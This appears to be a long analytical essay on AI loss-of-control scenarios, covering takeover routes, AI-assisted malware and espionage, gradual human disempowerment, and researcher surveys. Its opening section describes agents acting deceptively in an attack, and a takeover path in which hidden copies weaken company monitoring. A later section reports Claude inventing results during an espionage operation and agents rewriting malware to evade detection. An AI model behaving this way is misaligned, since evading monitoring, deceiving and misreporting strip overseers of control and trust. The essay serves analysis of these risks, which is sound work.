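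The incident was still a long way from a takeover. The agents gained no lasting power, and many stopped simply because their test runs ended. OpenAI could still switch them off, so people had not lost control in the sense used here. However, according to its technical report, the company discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack, that its agents had probably been responsible. The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI. The company could remove confidential information from their account, but they stated that it had made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions.

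Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests that people had set up incorrectly, the Anadolu Agency reported. This seems closer to an accident than to a bid for power. It is evidence that current models can break into real systems, but much weaker evidence of what they would do outside such a test.

A system that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to switch off. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that two leading models had passed more than 60% of its tests of the skills this would require, but that a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. Models have improved since then, so the second finding is probably less reliable than the first. Even a successful copy would need computers to run on and a way to pay for them, and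 it would be only a nuisance unless it gained much more power.

Yudkowsky's machine also had to persuade people to work for it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes the persuasion step considerably more believable than it was in 2008. Donating to a canvasser is an ordinary act, though, and it may be harder to persuade a guard to break an important rule by letting a dangerous machine out. But a machine that can talk to millions of people at once may not need to persuade the guard, since a few willing helpers elsewhere could be enough.

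There is no comparable evidence for the later steps. No AI system has built a technology that people could not match, or held off a government that was trying to stop it. Yet in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full takeover. She meant mainly that the agents had become more numerous, cooperative, ambitious and deceptive. Her comparison is easy to misread because these are changes in behavior, and a takeover also requires power.

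Cotra's route to that power, unlike Yudkowsky's, needs no nanotechnology, but it does need people to keep trusting the machines for a long time without noticing anything wrong. Agents would first keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. They would weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into the group, while the staff handed over more and more of the work. By the time the group controlled the company, governments and armed forces might depend on the company's systems. One reader doubted that the agents had any goal beyond finishing their task, and suggested that secrecy and cooperation just helped them finish it.

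Cotra expected that leading agents would probably be able to take the first step, forming a hidden group inside a company, within six months of August 2026. This prediction is much more definite than anything in Yudkowsky's chapter. It will be easy to confirm if a company catches such a group, but hard to refute otherwise.

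## Malware that impersonates people

The panel's most specific warning about criminals was about a smartphone virus. Campbell reported in July 2009 that the virus would silently monitor the owner's text messages, email, voice, diary and bank details, then use them to impersonate the owner with little or no guidance from the thieves who had planted it. Most of the researchers thought they could develop such a virus themselves. "If we could do it, they could," Tom Mitchell said of organised crime.

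Mitchell's reasoning is sound for any danger that depends mainly on programming skill, because criminals can learn to program or hire programmers. The scenario doesn't require human-level AI or a machine with its own aims, which helps explain why people who doubted an intelligence explosion took it seriously. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," said Tom Dietterich, another member of the panel. But Mitchell's conclusion depends on whether the researchers could have built such malware.

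### What the virus would have needed in 2009

Such a virus would need access to personal data, a model of the person, convincing speech and text, and the ability to act over weeks or months. Access was the easiest part, because phones already held their owners' messages, contacts and movements, and companies openly sold software for spying on other people's phones. Peter Szolovits, an AI researcher at MIT who was not on the panel, told Campbell that he hadn't verified all of the few thousand lines of code his phone ran, though smartphones of the time ran millions.

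Software could also learn a person's routine, such as when she left for work and whom she wrote to most often. But a routine is only a limited model of a person. A program could not work out what a woman would write to her sister just from the fact that she writes to her every Sunday.

The malware of 2009 fell furthest short of this scenario in speech and text. According to The New York Times, the scientists asked what a criminal could do with a speech synthesiser that could pass for a human being. Synthetic voices at the time mostly sounded mechanical, and no program could keep up an open-ended conversation for long. Malware could stay hidden for months and receive new instructions, but it followed a script and could not handle an unexpected reply.

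How much AI the virus needed depended on whom it had to fool. A bank's computer recognised a customer by a password and perhaps a code sent to her phone, and a virus on the phone could steal both without any AI. Fooling her sister, who might notice a single odd phrase, required better AI than anyone had. The researchers' confidence was therefore premature for the virus they described, though reasonable for a cruder one that only had to fool computers.

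### Conficker and the cockroach

According to The New York Times, some worms and viruses were already so hard to get rid of that they could be said to have reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. Conficker was the obvious example that year, though the newspaper did not name any.

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread to millions of computers through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed the month before. It could infect only machines that lacked the fix or had other weaknesses, such as weak passwords. In early 2009 security companies and the organisations that run Internet addresses worked together and largely stopped its makers from sending it commands. They could not clean the infected computers, because that was up to the owners, and many of them did not know anything was wrong. Copies were still turning up years later.

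Conficker lasted for much the same reasons as cockroaches, which breed quickly and hide well. Calling this "intelligence" overstates it, but the comparison is useful because it shows that software can outlast determined efforts to remove it without understanding anything.

### Is it loss of control?

The owner of a phone with a virus can wipe the phone or buy another, so a virus on one phone is not a loss of control. But even the people who release a program that copies itself may be unable to stop it. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a worm that copied itself much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers before he could do anything about it. Once defenders had cut off the makers of the Conficker worm, nobody controlled the remaining copies. Those copies did little except try to spread, however, so the harm was too small to count as a loss of control.

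Impersonation could make a worm much more serious, and it also weakens the usual remedy for fraud. A customer stops a fraud by telling her bank that she did not order the payment. If the worm can imitate her voice and has the answers to her security questions, the bank has to work out which caller is the customer. One person could settle this by visiting a branch, but if ten million people had the same problem in the same week, the banks would not have enough staff to see them. A worm that was as persistent as Conficker and could convincingly imitate the owner of every computer it infected could therefore come close to a real loss of control, although people had started it.

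One could object that malware that impersonates people is ordinary crime, since thieves have always pretended to be other people, and they want money rather than power over the world. The panel seems to have seen it this way, since Horvitz and Selman report the danger under shorter-term challenges and not under control. Horvitz's 2014 memo also lists criminal uses of AI and loss of control as separate topics.

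The objection is right about most fraud so far, but it is weaker against a program that needs little guidance. The thieves' own time is one of the main limits on crime, because a swindler can keep only a few conversations going at once. A swindler whose software does 90% of the work can do the work of ten, which is a serious but familiar problem. But if the software does all of the work, the number of victims no longer depends on the number of swindlers.

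Horvitz also imagined malware that would experiment to improve its skills before it began to steal. Such a program may find methods its owners would not have approved, and arresting the owners would not necessarily stop it.

### What the fraud figures show

In its report on 2025, the FBI counted losses from AI-related fraud for the first time. The total was $893 million, from 22,364 complaints, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI said criminals used AI to clone voices and to make false identity documents, fake social media profiles, and videos of public figures or the victims' relatives.

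The marketing news site PPC Land gives a total of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in reported losses, so the AI-related complaints made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for the rest. About seven-tenths of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to be expensive with or without AI, so the higher average does not prove that AI makes a fraud twice as profitable.

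The panel's scenario most closely resembles fraud in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts the losses from these calls at just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI-related total, though the calls may be badly under-reported.

Losses are far larger from impersonation reported without any mention of AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists losses of $797.9 million from criminals posing as government officials and $3 billion from "business email compromise". In a typical business email compromise, a criminal gets into a company's email or imitates its address, then poses as the boss or a supplier to redirect a payment. Some of these criminals first read the email for weeks to learn how the senders write, doing by hand much of what the panel expected a virus to do.

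The FBI warned that the figures for AI could be too low, and victims of a good imitation may never learn that a machine produced it. The figures could also be too high, because they depend on complaints that mention AI, and some victims may blame AI for a fraud that a person carried out without it.

### Espionage with little supervision

The panel also expected hostile governments to use AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the first detailed account of such a case, an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

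Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and deciding which data to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. This is quite close to the "little guidance" described in 2009, though people still made the most important decisions.

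Two details limit the comparison. Claude often exaggerated its success and sometimes invented results, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so people had to check what it reported. Also, the main impersonators were the attackers, who told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude accepted this for long enough to be useful to them. The account comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic had some reason to present its model as capable, but little reason to invent the failures.

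Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the same way of working had spread to ordinary criminals and to individuals with political motives. After breaking into a software provider, one criminal group collected more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work, though people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI systems to work together rather than for their technical skill.

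One case in the September report is closer to impersonation. An operator in China who spoke no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit people in Syria for covert work against Uyghurs. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and advised on what to say next, but refused to run fake personas on a large scale. Language and conversation had been the biggest obstacle in 2009, but they no longer posed much difficulty.

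### Malware that consults a language model

None of these operations put an intelligent program on the victim's own device. The first steps in that direction were two kinds of malware, PromptFlux and PromptSteal, which Google's researchers described in November 2025. Both used language models to change their behaviour during an attack. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported Google's claim that this was the first known use of AI-powered malware in a real attack.

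PromptSpy, which the Slovak security company ESET described in February 2026, looks more like the virus the panel had in mind. It runs on Android phones, can record the screen and capture the phone's unlock code, and seems to have targeted bank customers in Argentina. It sends a description of the screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns the next place to tap. This lets the malware work on phones with different menus, where a fixed script would fail.

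But ESET found that PromptSpy used Gemini only to stop the phone from closing the malicious app. The malware's main purpose was to let a person watch and operate the phone remotely. ESET had not detected it on any customer's phone and thought it might be only a demonstration, though a website apparently built to distribute it suggested otherwise.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) took the program more seriously. Its researchers noticed that the instruction stating the goal was separate from the rest of the text sent to Gemini, and concluded that the makers probably meant to give the program other tasks later. The two accounts are compatible, because ESET describes what the samples did and Google describes what their design would allow. However, a design is weaker evidence than an attack, and Google also calls much of the other malware that relies on language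 models experimental.

PromptSpy is also a little like a cockroach, in that it is hard to remove. If the owner tries to uninstall it, an invisible layer over the button intercepts the tap. The owner can get round this by restarting the phone in safe mode. PromptSpy's makers wrote this defence, so it is not evidence that a machine will develop a drive to protect itself.

More worryingly, a Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September report used AI agents to keep its malware from being detected. When security software recognised the malware, the agents rewrote and retested it until the software no longer did. Defenders had always been able to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, and this automation makes that less effective. In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw,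 which they had planned to exploit on a large scale. The attack required a valid password, so it would not have spread as the Conficker worm did. But a worm that could find new software flaws by itself would no longer depend on owners who forget to install updates.

### Why nobody has put the pieces together

Criminals can now collect a person's data, imitate her voice, hold a conversation and automate most of a long operation. There is still no well-documented case of a single program that does all of this on a phone, learns the owner's habits and then deals with her friends and her bank as if it were her. The panel correctly predicted the direction malware would take and criminals' interest in it, but the danger it considered short-term has not fully arrived after 17 years.

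One reason, judging by the fraud figures, may be that a thief who impersonates a particular person has to get into her phone and then fool people who know her. A thief who invents a successful investment adviser can skip both steps and use the same character on thousands of strangers. The panel may have been right that machines would imitate people but wrong to expect them to imitate real individuals.

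States have more reason to study particular individuals. Anthropic's September report describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The system writes, on request, a dossier on the user of any phone number. With it, a government does the patient learning about individuals that the panel described, but on a national scale and without stealing anyone's phone.

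Mitchell assumed that criminals would build their own AI, but most of those caught so far used a company's, and the company could cut them off. Nobody on the panel is recorded as having foreseen this safeguard. Anthropic closed the Chinese group's accounts, and Google disabled the services that PromptSpy relied on. The Malian system shows the safeguard's limits, because it runs on models installed on its own computers, and Anthropic acknowledged that banning the consultant did not switch it off. Nor could a company cut off a virus that carried its own model. Phones can already run small language models, though these are much less capable than the ones on company servers.

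## People handing work and decisions to machines

In the last of the seven scenarios, people lose control by handing over one task after another, because a machine does each one better or more cheaply, until they can no longer take the work back. Nobody attacks them, and the machines need no aims of their own. An AI company can cut off a criminal with almost no harm to anyone else, but it would find it much harder to cut off a system that hospitals, banks and power companies relied on every minute, even if everyone agreed that the system had started to make bad decisions.

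### Drifting into dependence

The most famous statement of this idea is a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy (2000) quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us*, having found it in a book by Kurzweil that names Kaczynski only on the page after the passage. Joy thought Kaczynski's crimes insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more decisions because the results were better. He did not expect people to give up power deliberately, or machines to seize it. As society grew more complex, people would eventually be unable to make the decisions that kept it running, and turning the machines off then "would amount to suicide". He also considered a future in which a small elite kept control of the machines, which is closer to the danger of a dictator with a robot army.

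This argument works only if people need the machines' decisions and have also lost the ability to make those decisions themselves. Most people could not make a stone axe, but they don't need one, and cities that need a water supply employ engineers who can repair it. Modern societies already depend on many systems that no single person understands, and they manage because thousands of specialists each understand a part. Kaczynski's scenario therefore requires that the specialists also disappear, or that the work become too hard for any group of them.

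Discussing Kurzweil's idea that humans would merge with robots, the computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That is some comfort about merging with robots, but it doesn't answer Kaczynski, because in his scenario getting used to the machines is how people would lose control. In a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled that futurists in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home while pessimists expected an apocalypse. Their example is a fair warning about dramatic forecasts, but dependence on machines could grow without looking dramatic at any stage.

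### When machines compete for work

Joy also quoted Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected robots to displace people through ordinary competition. Moravec compared this to what happened when a land bridge joined North and South America, and northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years. He thought robot industries would compete with each other for energy, materials and space, and drive their prices beyond what people could pay. He added that governments could tax the robots' output to support everyone in style, perhaps for a long time.

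The comparison with marsupials leaves out people's main advantage. People would start out owning the robots and writing the laws, so they could tax their competitors, which the marsupials could not do. Moravec's outcome depends on whether governments would keep taxing industries that had become much richer and more capable than the governments themselves.

Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, was more cheerful. In *Relax, Wage Slaves*, Brain (2003) called automated petrol pumps and supermarket checkouts the leading edge of a robotic revolution. His "Robotic Nation" essays predicted that smart robots would arrive from about 2030 and take roughly half of American jobs, according to his *Robotic Nation FAQ*. His remedy was to pay every citizen the same yearly stipend, which *Tell Your Friends about Robotic Freedom* puts at $25,000. The stipend would replace workers' lost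 income but not the bargaining power they had from being able to strike, since people living on it would have little to withhold from whoever paid it.

In 2008 Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky, explained in IEEE Spectrum why wages might rise for a long time before they fell. A machine replaces workers at the tasks it can do but makes them more valuable at the tasks it cannot. The second effect had generally been stronger so far, but he saw no reason it had to stay that way. In an invented example, a product sells for $200 and takes ten tasks to make, each of which takes a person an hour. A machine can do any task it has mastered for $1. An hour of human work brings in $20 when people do all ten tasks, and $191 when machines do nine of them. Once a machine masters the tenth, an hour of human work on it is worth only $1.

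| Tasks machines can do | Hours of human work per product | Most an employer could pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $20 |
| 5 | 5 | $39 |
| 9 | 1 | $191 |
| All 10 | 0 | $1 |

The example assumes that the price stays the same and that displaced workers find jobs at the remaining tasks, which would require people to buy far more of the product. Even so, it shows why high wages are poor evidence that workers are safe. Pay is highest just before machines can do the last task, then falls to the cost of the machine.

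### Handing control back

The AAAI panel came closest to this scenario when it discussed everyday automation. Horvitz and Selman noted a "natural increase of reliance on automation". The panel wanted machines to pass control smoothly to people, and Horvitz later gave China Airlines flight 006 as an example of what can go wrong when "the baton of control" passes between people and machines.

In February 1985, a Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines over the Pacific. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust, which hid how close the plane was to rolling over. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the plane rolled and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Everyone survived, though two people suffered serious injuries. The captain had always been able to take over, but he didn't have an accurate picture of the plane's condition. A person who takes over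 a decision from an opaque AI system may have the same problem.

The panel discussed liability, but its interim report does not spell out how liability affects which decisions companies hand to machines. A company that has to pay for its machines' mistakes will hand over a decision only when the machine is good enough, but it will hand over too much if the victims pay instead. Liability law therefore affects how many people stay in a position to intervene, but it works only when somebody can trace the harm to a particular decision.

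### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell to almost 1,000 points down on the day, then regained most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes. Staff from the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares, wrote the official inquiry report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

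The inquiry concluded that an investor triggered the crash by selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index, to protect shares it already owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor could have sold the contracts as a block or had a person manage the sale. Instead it used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

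That rule made sense in a calm market, where high volume usually means plenty of buyers, but it failed when fast trading programs created the volume by passing the same contracts to each other. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the selling program would sell 9,000 in the next. If the trading programs then resold contracts among themselves until the volume reached 200,000, the selling program would sell 18,000, even though no new buyers had appeared. During 14 seconds at the worst of the crash, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

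Many firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved strangely. This was sensible for each firm, but together the firms removed the buyers from the market. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* reports that this loss of buyers and sellers led some securities to trade at absurd prices. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

The fall ended after another automatic rule, in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system, stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. People had designed the pause and could undo much of the damage, so the crash was not a loss of control in the sense used here, although for a few minutes nobody could follow events. Shutting down a hospital or an electricity grid for five seconds would do much more harm than closing a market for that long.

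Understanding the crash took much longer, with the full findings taking almost five months. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that the SEC analysed data on more than 19 billion shares, along with the best quotes for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. The inquiry had not identified this as a cause. If a few minutes of trading by simple programs is so hard to explain, people may struggle to correct more capable systems that act at this speed all the time.

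### Why institutions serve people

The Flash Crash lasted minutes, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a change that could take decades and leave people permanently powerless. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to do their work. They think this need matters more than most of us realise, because nobody has seen it disappear.

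In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of economic output. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that life "can only get so bad when you're needed."

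If AI systems did most of this work, each of these reasons would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. This is only a tendency. Norway has enormous oil revenue and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was one long before it found the oil. Strong institutions may survive the loss of the conditions that created them, but Norway, unlike a state where AI did most of the work, still needs its people to run the country.

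Competition would push people to hand work and decisions to machines. If careful human supervision adds 3% to a company's costs and its profit margin is 2%, the company cannot keep supervising unless its rivals do too. Countries face similar pressure from their rivals. People could lose control this way without anyone intending it, even if every AI system followed its instructions faithfully.

The paper's most original point is that the obvious way to solve the economic problem would create a political one. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, as Brain and Moravec suggested, people would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues propose human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and measuring how much influence people still have. But they regard such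 limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from one in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food. Only the second resembles Moravec's forecast. The milder one could still be a loss of control, and would be easier to miss because the economy would appear to thrive.

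### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds the scenario implausible because hardly anyone in it fights back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. In the past, people have organised against technologies that threatened them, and governments have changed course. He also points out that expectations can change events, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes a run that ruins it. A widespread fear of losing influence could likewise provoke resistance long before the machines were good enough to make it hopeless.

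This argument is persuasive for the early stages, when workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. It is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider countermeasures and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. The disagreement is largely about timing, because resistance works best while institutions still need people, but the harm that would motivate it may not be obvious until later.

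It might also help if everyone had an AI adviser that reliably served their interests, because they could ask it where a policy would lead and vote accordingly. People could also own shares in the companies that replaced them. But good advice does not remove competitive pressure, since a company may know where competition is leading and still be unable to withdraw. Ownership is not a secure source of power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

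Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the picture of the future behind most of these arguments. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products, which is slow because organisations and laws have to change. According to a critic's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn that readers who adopted this view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. The argument is about how societies absorb technology, so a single weak or strong model is little evidence for or against it.

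Slow adoption gives people time to write laws and notice mistakes. Competition can also help people keep control, because a bank whose software loses a billion dollars will fall behind a more careful rival. However, competition only discourages mistakes that hurt the bank, and the public could gradually lose influence without the bank losing any money.

The same critic rightly objects that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, and the scenario of gradual dependence has always assumed slow change. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online post, adds that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook of Apple. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, but it is unclear where they would move next. The writer admits that this may misread Narayanan. If the reading is correct, the dispute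 with Kulveit and colleagues is narrower than the word "normal" suggests, and depends on whether people who supervise such decisions would really control them.

### Evidence from 2026

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take about 13 more years for every firm to use it. These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of adoption, but they are almost no help in judging how much control firms have given to machines, because a shop where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that lets software approve loans.

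*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a much closer look at supervision within a single company. It covers 802 software developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year. Staff reached this target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of the proposed changes.

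The number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company filled the gap mainly with automated review.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

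People were working harder than these percentages suggest. On these figures, they reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will spend more of their time controlling AI, because although reviewers did more of this work, the machines' output grew faster.

Quality did not visibly decline. Developers accepted about the same share of changes, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. He and his colleagues caution that these measures can miss hidden defects and hard-to-maintain code. The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so they regard its productivity gains as an upper limit rather than an industry average.

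The company had not lost control, because its managers could restore human review whenever they chose. Getting back to 89% would roughly require reviewers to cover about 30% more changes, or the company to produce about a quarter fewer. Restoring the earlier share of reviews with comments would take nearly twice as many reviews with comments. The company could manage these changes now, but they will become harder if output keeps growing faster than the number of reviewers, and a company whose rivals have dropped human review will be less willing to make them.

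Restoring review also requires people who know how to do it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their first estimate, published a year earlier from a large payroll company's records, was 13%. The update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, does not support Brain's forecast of mass unemployment, at least so far. AI may not have caused the whole gap, because technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

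The finding matters more for control than its size suggests, because experienced reviewers start as beginners. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop training people for work that the companies think machines will soon do. A company can change its review policy in a day, but if it has hired few beginners for ten years, it will need about another ten to train the experts it lacks.

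## How researchers' opinions changed between 2006 and 2026

Nobody seems to have polled AI researchers about each of the seven scenarios. Pollsters have mostly asked when machines would match people, or how likely AI was to lead to disaster in any way. There is no reliable count of how many researchers were worried in 2008. By the end of 2024, about half of those who answered the largest regular survey gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something comparably bad. Opinion has shifted, but treating the polls as a single trend would be misleading, because pollsters asked different people different questions.

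### Three small polls and a textbook

In July 2006, Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference fifty years after the summer meeting there that launched the field of AI. Participants answered seven questions, including when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% chose "More than 50 years" and another 41% chose "Never". AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, does not know how many people voted. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that many of the voters were probably students, and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness.

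The question's wording made it easy to answer "Never". Someone who expected machines to do every intellectual job might still doubt that they would simulate every aspect of a mind. The wording echoes the proposal for the 1956 meeting, which conjectured that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence (quoted in Moor 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*).

Two years later Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, the same as for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology and higher than the 1% for nuclear war. These answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers believed, because few of the respondents built AI systems and all of them had chosen to spend several days discussing such risks.

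The survey by Baum and two colleagues at the 2009 conference on general intelligence had only 21 respondents. Seven expected AI to do work worthy of a Nobel prize within 20 years, according to *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a post by destinyland on the news site Slashdot, and five expected superhuman intelligence to come with it. Four put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60% once an AI could pass for a person in conversation. The respondents wanted to build such machines, so people could both hope for the technology and fear it. They were also far more optimistic about dates than the voters at Dartmouth, but this had much more to do with who was surveyed than with three years of progress.

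Students could also read about the danger in the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google. The third edition, which came out in December 2009, listed the end of the human race among six possible risks of AI. It covered Good's intelligence explosion and cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro. One of its examples was a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) retells the example. The robot repeatedly dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again, because its owner asked it to collect dirt when the goal should have been a clean floor. The textbook gave the risks a few pages near the end of more than a thousand. Their inclusion shows that the subject was respectable enough to teach, but not how many lecturers taught it.

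### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. The respondent numbers for the first three rounds come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio describes them in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

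| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | Year with a 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every job | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | about 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

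In 2016, researchers expected to wait 45 years for machines that beat people at every task. In 2024, they expected to wait 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop reflect the passage of time, and the other 19 reflect changed expectations. Most of the change in expectations came between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. Between those rounds, AI Impacts widened its invitations from two conferences to six conferences and journals, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release is the more likely cause.

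The last column combines answers to different questions. The 2016 figure is for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, once machines can outperform people. The later figures are for extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift near the middle can move it from 5% to 10%. The average rose less, from 14.4% to 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51% across three wordings, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

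These answers do not show which scenario respondents had in mind, since permanent disempowerment could come from a machine takeover, a dictator with a robot army or slow dependence on software. The 2016 round is a rare record of opinion on particular arguments. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that only 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more likely right than not, while half thought it was unlikely to be right. But about 70% thought Stuart Russell's warning about highly capable machines with badly chosen goals described at least a moderately important problem. By 2016, worries like Omohundro's seem to have spread further among researchers than worries like Good's.

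Support for safety research grew too. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in 2016. But the definition of safety included making systems more robust and trustworthy, which researchers could support without believing in a machine takeover.

The surveys also don't represent everyone who works on AI. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. People who worry about AI may be more willing to respond, but so may enthusiasts. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less in the places AI Impacts draws on. Everyone answered before the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of 2026.

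### How much depends on the question

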